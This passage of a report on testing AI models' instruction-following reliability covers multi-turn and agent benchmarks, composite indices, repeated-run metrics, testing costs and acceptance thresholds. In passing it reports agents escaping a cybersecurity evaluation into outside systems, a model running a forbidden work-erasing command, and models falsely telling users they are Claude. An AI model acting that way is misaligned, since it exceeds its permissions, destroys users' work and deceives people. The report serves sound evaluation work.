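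*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) used conversations of exactly 50 turns. The researchers collected 1,446 constraints from real conversations, keeping those that suited most requests, that models seldom met by default, and that three judges usually agreed on. Simulated users with different jobs and interests then asked questions about their daily activities. The researchers ran 11 models, ten of them open, on 1,400 conversations and counted a turn as successful if the reply met every constraint in force.

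| Constraints | Average fall in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50 |
|---|---|
| One, from the start | 26% |
| Three, from the start | 38% |
| One at the start and two added later | 63% |
| Added or replaced at random | 27% |

The 63% fall is partly due to the number of constraints, which rose from one at the start to three at the end. But even with all three in force, accuracy was lower than when the user had given all three at the start. Accuracy fell less for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The drop was at most 12% with one constraint or with random changes, 25% with three constraints from the start, and 40% when constraints accumulated.

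When the user replaced an old constraint with a new one, average accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even at turn 41, though it then usually fell faster than it had at the start. This recovery suggests that the decline depends more on how long ago the user gave the instruction than on the length of the conversation. Repeating an instruction every few turns might therefore help, but SEQUOR didn't test reminders.

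The absolute scores depend on an imperfect judge. In a separate trial, it rejected 11.5% of responses that a model had written to satisfy a constraint. The researchers checked only some of those responses by hand, so some may have broken the constraint. An error rate like this lowers the score at every turn, but does not by itself explain why later turns are worse. When a conversation became too long for a model to read, the researchers also used a sliding window, which normally drops the oldest messages, so the model may sometimes have lost the instruction.

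The tests also differ in how they treat a mistake that the model later corrects. Suppose the rule is to use no commas, and a five-turn conversation has commas only in the third reply:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| SysBench, instruction satisfaction | 80%, because four of the five turns comply |
| SysBench, session stability | 40%, because only the first two turns count |
| IHEval and MultiChallenge | Pass, because only the final reply counts |
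| EvolIF | Four successful turns and one recovery, and the count towards three failures restarts |
| SEQUOR | A failure at turn 3 and full credit at the other turns |

In MultiChallenge and IHEval, the earlier replies are part of the prompt, so the model under test didn't write any rule violations they contain. Testing only the final reply takes less compute and gives every model the same conversation, but it doesn't show how often a model would have broken the rule if it had written the earlier replies itself.

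### Checking a coding agent's instructions

*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of testing to coding agents. These agents receive standing instructions from many places, including the system prompt, the user, notes from earlier sessions, and a project policy file that may set rules for naming files or writing tests. The scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, can add reminders that the user never sees. The test has 217 tasks in 34 prepared environments and uses the scaffolds Claude Code, Kilo and Droid.

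To write the checklists, the researchers ran a GPT-5.1 agent on each task 16 times and recorded every message and action. GPT-5.1 turned the instructions in each recording into yes-or-no checks, then combined the 16 lists into one. People and a language model reviewed the results together. This produced 7,098 checks, about 33 per task. The recordings were necessary because some instructions appear only after the agent takes a particular action. If an instruction never comes up in a run, its check does not count.

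Three judges then reviewed the full record of each tested agent's work, so an agent can fail a check even if its final code is correct. Whether an agent can pass by correcting a mistake depends on the check. An agent fails a check that bans emoji if it uses one at any point, but it could reasonably pass a check on a file's name by renaming the file later.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the eight models, passing 85.6% of checks, but it passed every check on only 28.1% of tasks. Doubao-Seed-1.8 passed 79.8% of checks, about six points fewer, but it passed every check on only 9.7% of tasks, about a third as many.

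For most models, the share of tasks with no violations fell as the number of turns rose, but Opus 4.5 continued to do well. Tasks that take more turns are probably harder, so length may not be the cause of the drop. In another experiment, the researchers told the models which checks they had failed and had them try again. Opus 4.5's share of tasks with no violations in that experiment rose from 38.4% to 45.6%, so it still broke at least one instruction on more than half of them.

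Two people independently audited a sample of the checks and found that more than 95% were clear, based on an actual instruction, and free of conflicts or duplication. That is good for single checks but less reassuring for the stricter score. If 2% of checks were faulty and the faults fell at random, about half of the tasks would contain at least one. The effect on scores could be smaller, since an agent might still pass a faulty check. The audit did not cover the judges' verdicts. Opus 4.5 passed every check on 25.9% to 31.3% of tasks, depending on the judge.

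### Following a written policy while using tools

τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents, gives the agent a written policy and tools that read or change a company's database. A language model plays the customer, who may request something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a ticket that doesn't qualify. Afterwards, a program compares the database with the correct final state. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and in the retail setting it had less than a 25% chance of completing a task eight times in a row.

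A 2025 successor, τ²-bench, added a telecoms setting where the customer can also use tools, so the agent may have to guide them through a repair. Thinkingbox scores agents similarly, and even the most consistent model tested failed at least once on more than half of the tasks.

Comparing databases is objective, but it can miss violations that don't change the final database. If the policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing an order, an agent that makes the right change without asking will still pass. An agent that issues the wrong refund and then reverses it might also pass. To test such rules, the tester needs to record the agent's actions and check each relevant one, as in OctoBench.

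### An edit at step 30

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug without editing any files in the `legacy` folder. It fixes the bug in 50 steps but edits a file in that folder at step 30. In another run, it makes the same edit but restores the file at step 35.

| Measure | Edit left in place | Edit undone at step 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixed at the end | Pass | Pass |
| Folder unchanged at the end | Fail | Pass |
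| Steps that comply | 49 of 50 (98%) | 48 of 50 (96%) |
| Steps before the first violation | 29 of 50 (58%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |
| No violation at any step | Fail | Fail |

The agent that repaired its mistake has the lower share of compliant steps, because restoring the file is another edit to the folder. The tester should decide before the test whether repairs count as violations.

The final outcome is the right measure for someone who will review the work before using it, as long as the review includes the folder, because a test that checks only the bug would pass both runs. If the folder is back in its original state, the reviewer may not care what happened at step 30.

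The share of compliant steps is more useful to a developer who wants to know where an agent goes wrong, but it depends on which steps are counted. If the agent edited a file in only eight of the first run's 50 steps, it complied in seven of those eight, or 87.5%. An agent could raise the 98% by reading more files, without editing more carefully, so it is better to count only steps where it could plausibly have broken the instruction.

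Someone deciding whether an agent can work unsupervised most needs to know whether any violation occurred. Version control can restore a file in `legacy`, but it can't recall an email or bring back a deleted database that has no backup. This measure also depends on task length. An agent with an independent 1% chance of a violation at each step would complete about 61% of 50-step tasks without one, but only 13% of 200-step tasks. Testers should report the number of steps with the result.

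### When following the instruction is wrong

All of these scores assume that the instruction is correct. Ding and colleagues also wrote 32 tasks in which two instructions conflict, and recorded which one each model followed. Some results show that a model can follow an instruction and still do something undesirable.

In one conflict, the system prompt requires English, but the user asks for Chinese and says they can't read English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the user about the rule and continued in English. This follows the order of priority but gives the user an answer they can't read. The developer may never have considered such a user when writing the rule.

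Another system prompt tells the model that it is a Claude agent. The user then asks for the truth about whether it is Claude or GPT. All eight models said they were Claude, which was false for the six made by other companies. Ding and colleagues don't consider this a genuine conflict, because the system prompt provides the answer, so by their standard all eight models complied.

Obeying the system prompt can also protect the user. In a third conflict, the system prompt forbids a command that can permanently erase recent work, and the user asks the agent to run it. Six of the eight models never ran the command. Doubao-Seed-1.8 obeyed the ban 25% of the time, and ChatGLM-4.6 never obeyed it, although it took precautions such as checking the state of the project first. These rates come from very few tasks, so they are more useful as examples of behaviour than as estimates of its frequency.

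A compliance score doesn't measure whether the rules themselves are useful, harmful or mistaken. An agent that obeyed every instruction, including one to mislead a customer, would score 100%. If the bug in the earlier example were in the `legacy` folder itself, the agent couldn't fix it without breaking the instruction. Stopping to explain the problem would be better than editing the folder without permission, but a test that counts only completed tasks would fail an agent that stopped and might pass one that made the edit.

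Testers can include tasks in which the right response is to ask, object or refuse, and score them separately. Each needs its own rubric, with questions such as "Did the agent report that the bug was in the forbidden folder?" and "Did it leave the folder unchanged?" If these tasks counted towards the ordinary compliance score, a model could raise its average by following more bad instructions.

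## Reading reliability results beside breadth scores

Someone choosing a model will usually see a breadth score first, because it is the easiest result to find. The best-known breadth scores are now composite indices, which combine many benchmarks into one number. They help narrow the choice to a few models, but an operator also needs to know how often a model will fail at the intended task.

### How two current indices are built

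Artificial Analysis, the comparison site, publishes an Intelligence Index that is a weighted average. In November 2026 it was at version 5.0.1, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes as nine evaluations in four categories, each worth a quarter of the score:

| Category | Evaluation | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Business projects with many source files | 15% |
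| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated office apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks at a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific tasks at the command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Physics problems | 10% |
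| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with a penalty for invented answers | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 difficult questions of knowledge and reasoning | 10% |

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates capability with a statistical model first developed for school exams, where students sit papers of differing difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as:

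score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C is the model's capability (its published ECI value), and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise as C passes D. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. So a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

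Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from published results and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The ECI drew on 41 benchmarks in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Models don't all have to take the same tests, so the ECI can compare models released years apart, even after the older benchmarks have become too easy. The Artificial Analysis index can't do this as directly because its tests and weights change. Version 5.0 removed four evaluations in October 2026.

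Both indices show progress on the hardest tasks well, since their makers keep adding difficult tests. They can also show gaps between fields if the reader looks past the overall score. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who compares models, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 26.0 overall on version 5.0 but 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. A company that wanted help with office documents would learn more from the knowledge-work score. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* re-estimates a model's capability using only the benchmarks from one field.

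### Where instruction following went

The Artificial Analysis index no longer includes a dedicated instruction-following test. Artificial Analysis added IFBench in August 2025 and removed it in June 2026, explaining that it had become saturated and no longer separated the leading models well enough (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company still runs IFBench on new models, five times per prompt, but the result does not count toward the index.

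Removing a saturated test makes sense for an index meant to rank models. But if every leading model broke a constraint on one prompt in ten, the test would be useless for ranking them but still very informative for an operator.

Other parts of the index still test some instruction following. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks with 1,275 criteria, and a response passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. In AutomationBench-AA, an agent gets zero for a task if it breaks a guardrail, meaning a condition that held at the start and must not change. FrontierCode also gives zero for failing any of its essential checks. These three evaluations make up 25% of the index, and a model that failed every GDP.pdf task would lose at most five points out of 100. A low score on any of the three could come from ignoring a requirement or from lacking the skill to meet it, and the overall index does not distinguish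 the two.

Other parts of the scoring are deliberately lenient about failures to follow instructions. Artificial Analysis's multiple-choice prompt requires a last line such as "Answer: A". If the model leaves this out, the scoring program tries eight other patterns, including a lone letter at the end of the response. This is fair in a test of knowledge, where a correct answer should get credit whatever its format, but it means a model could miss the required format every time without losing a point. Artificial Analysis also retries a request up to 30 times if the provider's service fails, so its scores mostly leave out service failures that users would notice.

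Artificial Analysis runs each task once in evaluations worth 45% of the index. In the rest, it runs each task three or five times, but the index uses only the average, which hides how consistent the results were. Artificial Analysis has the results to calculate pass^3 or pass^5 for that 55%, and it already reports pass^5 for AA-AnalystAgent, a set of 80 data-analysis tasks outside the index.

The ECI has the same limitation. It is calculated from a single score for each model on each benchmark, and those scores don't show variation between runs. Its published 90% interval describes uncertainty about a model's capability, not how much the model's responses vary.

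### How closely scores move together

A separate reliability test might seem unnecessary if models that do well on breadth also did well on reliability. Models that do well on one breadth test do tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between those in different fields. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.68 means that about one in four pairs of models rank in opposite order on the two benchmarks.

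These figures probably overstate how well a buyer can predict one benchmark result from another. Epoch AI included any pair of benchmarks with at least five models in common, and notes that models released years apart will differ on almost any task. A buyer usually chooses between models released within a few months of each other, which differ less and are harder to rank.

Several studies have used factor analysis or related methods, which look for a small number of hidden abilities that could explain results on many tests. In 2023, Ilić found one general factor in language models, while Burnell and colleagues found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large component and a much smaller one of borderline significance. Models that scored high on the smaller component tended to be good at agent tasks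 and worse at vision and mathematics.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They concluded that the usual ways of reporting scores underestimate how strongly benchmarks are related. They also found that results on some test items depended on each other, so those items provide less evidence than the same number of independent items would.

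A strong general factor is a property of a group of models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) treats 39 models as if they were people taking 14 tests, and points out that in psychology "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. A correlation shows that models good at one test tend to be good at another, but not that any of them succeeds every time.

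Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* suggests that scores on different benchmarks may correlate because companies work on many fields separately, so that each new model improves in all of them. If so, the general factor partly reflects what developers chose to work on, and a property that few of them measured could lag behind.

There is less evidence comparing instruction following with other abilities, and it is mixed. Young and colleagues found that 66.4% of 256 models could find the first prime number after 10,000, but only 7.8% could extract the letters of a word, reverse them and format the result. Most people would find the letter task easier, so a good score on hard tasks doesn't guarantee success on easy ones. Yoon and colleagues found a trade-off between meeting IFBench constraints and answering well, which also suggests that one ability can't be used as a measure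 of the other.

Models also rank differently when prompts are repeated or reworded, as Gemma 3 27B's rise on IFEval++ showed. For the six leading models on Thinkingbox, the rank correlation between the average pass rate and pass^20 is only 0.6. It would probably be higher for all 18 models, because the weakest do badly on both measures, but a buyer is more likely to be choosing among the top six.

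### Why a ranking doesn't settle the choice

Even a perfect rank correlation between breadth and reliability wouldn't show whether any model is reliable enough to run without someone checking its work. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on a breadth index, and break an operator's instructions on 30%, 20% and 10% of requests. The order is the same on both measures, so the correlation is 1. It would also be 1 if they broke the instructions on 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.1% of requests. At those lower rates, even the cheapest model might be good enough to run unchecked, while at the higher rates none of them would be.

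Real results show the same thing. GPT-5, LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3 0.6B ranked in the same order on the original IFEval prompts and on groups of ten variants, but GPT-5's failure rate was about five times as high on the groups as on the original prompts. An operator who knew only the ranking could not work out one failure rate from the other.

A deployment decision depends on whether the failure rate is low enough for a particular use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* argues that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, the conditions in which the system will operate, and documented evidence. A leaderboard position provides none of these. For the sleep post, failure could mean missing any of the five constraints, and the conditions would include real users' phrasings and the product's temperature setting. The evidence would be the number of failures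 in a stated number of runs.

Epoch AI calls an ECI value an abstract number on its own, and provides curves that convert it into an expected score on each benchmark. The curves cover only benchmarks, so making one for the sleep post would require testing a range of models on it, which the index was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Did agents become more reliable as they became more accurate?

The agent study by Rabanser and colleagues, first released in February 2026 and later updated, provides the most direct evidence on whether the two properties rise together. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 GAIA tasks involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. They used only 26 of τ-bench's airline customer service tasks, the ones an earlier review had found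 free of errors.

Each agent ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of each task, changed the format of its data, and made tools fail 20% of the time. Afterwards, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. The results differed a great deal between the four dimensions:

| Dimension | What the study measured | Result in newer models |
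|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs had the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Accuracy after rewording, tool failures or format changes, as a share of normal accuracy | Already near the maximum for tool failures and formats; modest gains on rewording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matched the actual success rate, and whether it was higher for successes than for failures | Confidence matched the success rate better; it separated successes from failures better only on τ-bench |
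| Safety | How often the agent broke rules, and how serious the violations were | Clearly fewer violations |

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but overall reliability improved less, particularly on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier. An agent that slightly misreads a reworded request has few wrong actions to choose from, whereas on the open web it may start a different search.

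The overall score averages the first three dimensions in the table. It leaves out safety because an average would hide rare disasters. That is a good reason, but safety is also the dimension that improved most clearly and is closest to instruction following. The safety rules for τ-bench include verifying a customer's identity, charging the right amount and refusing exceptions that the policy forbids. The most capable model from each company had the best compliance with these rules. On this evidence, following explicit rules improved with capability, even though consistency did not. The evidence is limited to 26 tasks, and GPT-4o, a much older model, judged the violations.

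The formulas also make the overall score depend on accuracy, which complicates the comparison. Under the outcome-consistency formula given earlier, an agent that succeeds 10% of the time on every task scores 0.64. If its success rate rises to 50%, its score falls to 0, and at 90% it returns to 0.64. The effect is weaker for real agents because they face a mixture of easy and hard tasks, but an agent could still become much more accurate without its consistency score rising, simply because of how the score is calculated.

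Predictability has the opposite problem. The study measures it with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result. An agent that can't tell its successes from its failures, and always states its true average success rate, a, would score 1 − a(1 − a). That is 0.75 for an agent that is right half the time and 0.91 for one that is right 90% of the time, so the second agent looks more predictable only because it is more accurate.

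The study therefore doesn't fully separate reliability from accuracy. Its results for the separate dimensions are more informative than the overall trend.

### How the required success rate changes measured ability

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In late 2025, on METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%.

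For the same model on the same set of tasks, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% made the horizon almost 11 times shorter. Someone who read only the longer figure might give the model half a day's work, and it would fail about half the time.

METR's method fits a curve of the same shape as Epoch AI's, using the logarithm of task length as the measure of difficulty. Extending the curve through the two published figures gives a horizon of about seven minutes at 90% success and two minutes at 95%. These extrapolations are very rough, because at high success rates a few failures on short tasks can change the curve considerably. They suggest why METR's headline figure is little help in judging work that has to succeed almost every time.

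The figures are old, and METR has since revised its tasks, so these results don't describe current models. Even the 80% horizon is an average over different tasks, so it doesn't show whether the model would succeed at the same task every time.

### Is unreliability only incomplete capability?

A sceptic could argue that all this describes models that aren't yet good enough. Epoch AI's formula makes the argument precise if C is a model's capability and D is the difficulty of a single task. The model almost always succeeds when C is far above D, almost always fails when C is far below D, and gets mixed results when the two are close. Inconsistent results would then suggest that the task is at the edge of the model's ability, and a more capable model would pass it every time.

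Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that is right every time is also perfectly consistent, just as a classifier that never makes a mistake can't be unfair to any group. But they argue that current agents are far from that point on realistic tasks and will probably remain so, because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. This argument is weaker for easy tasks, because users will still need things like 400-word blog posts, which don't get harder to write as models improve.

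Their stronger reply is that models with about the same accuracy can fail in different ways, as GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 did on Thinkingbox. A formula with one capability number per model would predict about the same pattern for both. To fit these results, the formula would also need a slope for each model, which measures how sharply the model goes from success to failure as tasks get harder. A reliability test measures this slope, among other things, but a breadth score leaves it out.

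Waiting for more capable models may also take longer than the objection suggests. According to the formula, once failures are rare, making them ten times rarer takes about 11 more ECI points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, and about 29 on one as shallow as WeirdML. Going from one failure in a hundred to one in ten thousand would take twice as many points. For comparison, GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures are only a rough guide, because the formula was not designed to predict such small failure rates.

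Faulty test items can also make a capable model look unreliable, as Vendrow and colleagues found in older benchmarks. To measure the effect on agents, Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 τ-bench airline tasks with results on the 26 that had no known errors. On those 26, accuracy was higher for every agent, and predictability and safety were better for almost all of them. An agent that solves a task correctly but is graded against a wrong answer key looks overconfident, and removing the faulty tasks removes this scoring error.

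Consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve. This makes sense because a wrong answer key makes an agent fail in every run, which counts as consistent. Wrong answer keys therefore can't explain why results vary between runs, though an ambiguous task could cause such variation if the agent interprets it differently each time.

Some failures come from a lack of ability, and more capable agents broke fewer rules in the τ-bench study. The evidence suggests that reliability depends partly on capability, but too loosely for an operator to work out one from the other.

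### Four kinds of model

The reliability a use requires depends largely on who checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a helpful assistant, because a person reviews its output, but would be unacceptable working alone. Consistency also isn't always desirable, since someone who asks ten times for blog series ideas probably wants ten different lists.

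The profiles below depend on what the model is used for, so the same model could be reliable enough for drafting but not for issuing refunds. "Narrow" means the model does well on only a few kinds of task.

| Profile | Which tests expose it | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Broad and reliable | It has a high breadth score, and also passes repeated and reworded versions of the operator's own prompts | Varied work with little review, with safeguards on actions that can't be undone |
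| Broad but unreliable | Its breadth score may match that of a reliable model; repeated runs show a large gap between pass@k and pass^k | Drafting, research and coding, where a person or program checks each result and can try again |
| Narrow but reliable | It has a low breadth score, but nearly always passes repeated runs of one task | A fixed, high-volume job, such as turning invoices into JSON, with other requests sent elsewhere |
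| Narrow and unreliable | A breadth test shows the missing skills, and a few repeated runs show failures even on tasks it can do | Low-stakes experiments, or cheap attempts from which a checker picks a good one |

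## Making reliability tests a routine part of model evaluation

An operator can test a model once to find out which of these profiles fits it, but the answer may change with a new model version, system prompt or tool. Repeating the test would be easier if developers published reliability results with every release, as they do with breadth scores. OpenAI's launches in late 2026 show that at least one large developer has begun to do this, though not consistently.

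### What developers publish

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post from September 2026, leads with scores on very hard tasks, including 98% on a set of research-level mathematics problems and 100% on a cybersecurity test. The result closest to instruction following comes from a test that OpenAI built after its agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and got into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. It measures how often a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of cases. Fifty cases without a failure would still be consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 6%.

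Developers also publish system cards, longer documents about a model's safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section called "Obeying Restrictions", with tests of whether the model respects warnings and automatic reviews of its actions, and whether it leaves a planted temptation alone while working on hard hacking problems. These tests cover standing instructions in agent work, so the results don't help an operator estimate how often the model will miss a word count.

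When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it said the model answered 62.5% of the AA-AnalystAgent questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK. The benchmark has 80 tasks, so the score represents 50 of them and has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The model's average pass rate could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it failed the other 30 tasks every time, to 92.5%, if it failed each of them only once. The developer therefore needs to report both the average pass rate and the share of tasks passed on every attempt.

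The same launch shows why settings matter. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. Those nine are 7% of the test, so including them could move Fable's score by several points in either direction.

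### What evaluators publish

Kelly and colleagues note that few benchmarks for leading models measure consistency over repeated runs or over variants of a prompt, and they know of none that combines the two for simple text and image tasks. Their test, Humanity's First Exam, now has a public leaderboard on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. They report 95% intervals with their main results, which is closer to what an operator needs than a single average. They have released only about a fifth of the 544 prompts. Because the exam comes from Google DeepMind and ranks the company's own models, outside evaluators should try to reproduce the results.

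Scale AI published margins of error of 1.3 to 2.1 points for scores on its private instruction-following test. The margins were useful because the models ranked third to sixth were only 1.3 points apart, so their order could easily have been due to chance.

### Binding rules and advice

The law leaves most decisions about testing to developers and operators. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding duty on reliability. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, including to some systems used in hiring and education, these systems will need to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers will also have to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum pass rate or number of runs, and it wouldn't cover an assistant that only writes blog posts.

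The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but the purpose is to find and reduce large-scale risks. A developer can choose to sign the EU's code of practice to help show that it complies.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes two voluntary guidance documents from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The AI Risk Management Framework divides the work into governing (which includes control over changes), mapping the context, measuring performance through tests and monitoring, and managing the risks. A newer draft, TEVV-Athlon, has four stages: setting objectives, building evaluations for the context, applying the measurements and questioning the evidence. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is also voluntary, although a customer can make certification a condition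 of a contract.

An operator could complete all four parts of NIST's framework and still run each prompt only once. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* is more specific about when to test, recommending that operators document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever the change affects, because results from the old configuration may no longer be valid. For the sleep post, even a new sentence in the system prompt would count as a change.

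### What a full test costs

IFEval requires 541 responses if each prompt is run once. Using ten cousin prompts for each original, as in IFEval++, requires 5,410 responses, and running each cousin prompt ten times requires 54,100.

Prices from Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, give an idea of the cost. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10. Suppose each prompt has 100 tokens. A response might have 700 tokens, or 6,000 if the model reasons first, which is roughly what the Qwen models needed on ComplexIF. OpenAI charges for reasoning as output, so the four plans would cost:

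| Plan | Responses | Sol, 700 tokens | Sol, 6,000 tokens | Astra, 700 tokens | Astra, 6,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts, one run | 541 | $4 | $33 | $16 | $130 |
| Ten cousin prompts, one run | 5,410 | $39 | $326 | $156 | $1,303 |
| Ten cousin prompts, ten runs | 54,100 | $390 | $3,257 | $1,558 | $13,027 |
| Screening first (explained below) | 14,779 | $106 | $890 | $426 | $3,559 |

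A company choosing a model for a large product can afford even the full plan, but it is expensive for a small team that wants to repeat it after every change. A program can check constraints on form for almost nothing, but people's time can cost more than generating the responses. If 4% of the 54,100 responses fail, reading the 2,164 failures at one minute each would take 36 hours.

Agent tasks cost far more per run. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) puts the cost per task on the Artificial Analysis index at about $7.76 for Gemini 4 Carbon and $12.99 for Claude Fable 5.1. At those prices, running 100 tasks ten times each would cost about $7,760 with Gemini 4 Carbon and $12,990 with Claude Fable 5.1.

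### Screening before the extra runs

Most of the 54,100 responses would come from prompts that the model nearly always passes. The tester can save money by running everything once and then choosing where to add runs. Suppose the model fails 5% of the 5,410 prompts on the first run:

| Stage | Prompts | New runs of each | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every cousin prompt | 5,410 | 1 | 5,410 |
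| Repeat the prompts that failed | 270 | 9 | 2,430 |
| Repeat the tenth of the passing prompts most likely to fail | 514 | 9 | 4,626 |
| Repeat a random sample of the other passing prompts | 257 | 9 | 2,313 |
| Total | | | 14,779 |

This is 27% of the full plan. To choose the 514 prompts, the tester can rank the prompts that passed by their similarity to those that failed. In the safety study by Broadwater and Broadwater, this method did almost as well as a trained program. The other cousin prompts in a failed group will often rank near the top.

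Their results give some reason to expect this to work. Of the 771 prompts that Qwen 2.5 7B failed at least once in five runs, it failed 764 again in a separate test with 150 runs, so failures in the screening were seldom flukes. The highest-ranked prompts also had hidden failures roughly twice as often as average. Instruction-following prompts could behave differently, and a single screening run provides less data for the ranking than five.

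The tester has to weight the results afterwards. Say the model passes all nine new runs on 108 of the 270 failed prompts, 463 of the 514 high-risk ones and 252 of the 257 random ones. Simply adding these up gives 823 of 1,041, or 79%. But the random sample represents 4,626 prompts, so each prompt in it counts 18 times:

(108 + 463 + 18 × 252) / 5,410 = 94.4%

This estimates pass^9 for the whole set. The estimate leaves out the first run because the tester used that run to choose the prompts. Including it would make the failed group look worse than it is and the passing groups look better.

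The weighting also makes the random sample the main source of uncertainty. Its five failures represent an estimated 90 prompts, but the 95% interval would run from about 30 to 210 if the prompts were independent. Nine runs can also miss rare failures.

The screened plan would suit a change of model. For smaller changes, the operator could run a fixed set of 50 prompts ten times each, which would cost about $120 with Astra and long reasoning. A fall in the pass rate from 98% to 95% would be about 2.6 standard errors, enough to notice in most cases. A fall from 98% to 97% would be about one standard error, and the operator would need several thousand runs to detect it reliably.

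### What a report should contain

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the test and to see which kind of failure the model has. The entries below are for an imaginary test of 100 prompts like the sleep post, each with five constraints:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 private prompts, version 3, with five published as samples |
| Model and settings | Dated model version, full system prompt, temperature 1, medium reasoning, limit of 8,000 output tokens |
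| Checker | Version 1.4 with strict scoring; accepted all 20 known good posts and rejected all 60 faulty ones |
| Judge | Dated model version and full judging prompt; agreed with a person on 188 of 200 verdicts |
| Runs | Ten per prompt, spread over five days |
| Excluded or empty responses | None excluded; three empty, counted as failures |
| Constraint-level pass rate | 98.6% (97.8% to 99.4%) |
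| Task-level pass rate | 95.0% (92.4% to 97.6%) |
| pass^10 | 78% (69% to 85%) |
| Intervals | 95%, with each prompt as one cluster |

Any one of these rates can be misread without the others. Readers who saw only the first might think the model was almost perfect, although 22 of the 100 prompts failed at least once. With only pass^10, they might think more than a fifth of responses were bad, when 50 out of 1,000 were.

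The tester should list the failures by prompt. If four prompts produced 24 of the 50 failures, fixing those four would remove nearly half the failures. The report should also state whether pass^k is a plug-in or an unbiased estimate.

### Setting an acceptance threshold

The operator should decide what result is good enough before running the test, and the cost of a failure is the natural place to start. Suppose a person can check each response at a cost of c, and an unnoticed failure costs L. If the model fails with probability f, skipping the check saves c but costs f × L on average. Skipping it therefore makes sense only when:

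f < c / L

Here are three cases with invented costs, assuming that the check catches every failure:

| Use | Cost of a check | Cost of a failure | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean runs needed to support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blog post that is too short | $1 | $5 | 20% | 14 |
| A refund that breaks the policy | $1 | $200 | 0.5% | 598 |
| A deleted database | $1 | $100,000 | 0.001% | About 300,000 |

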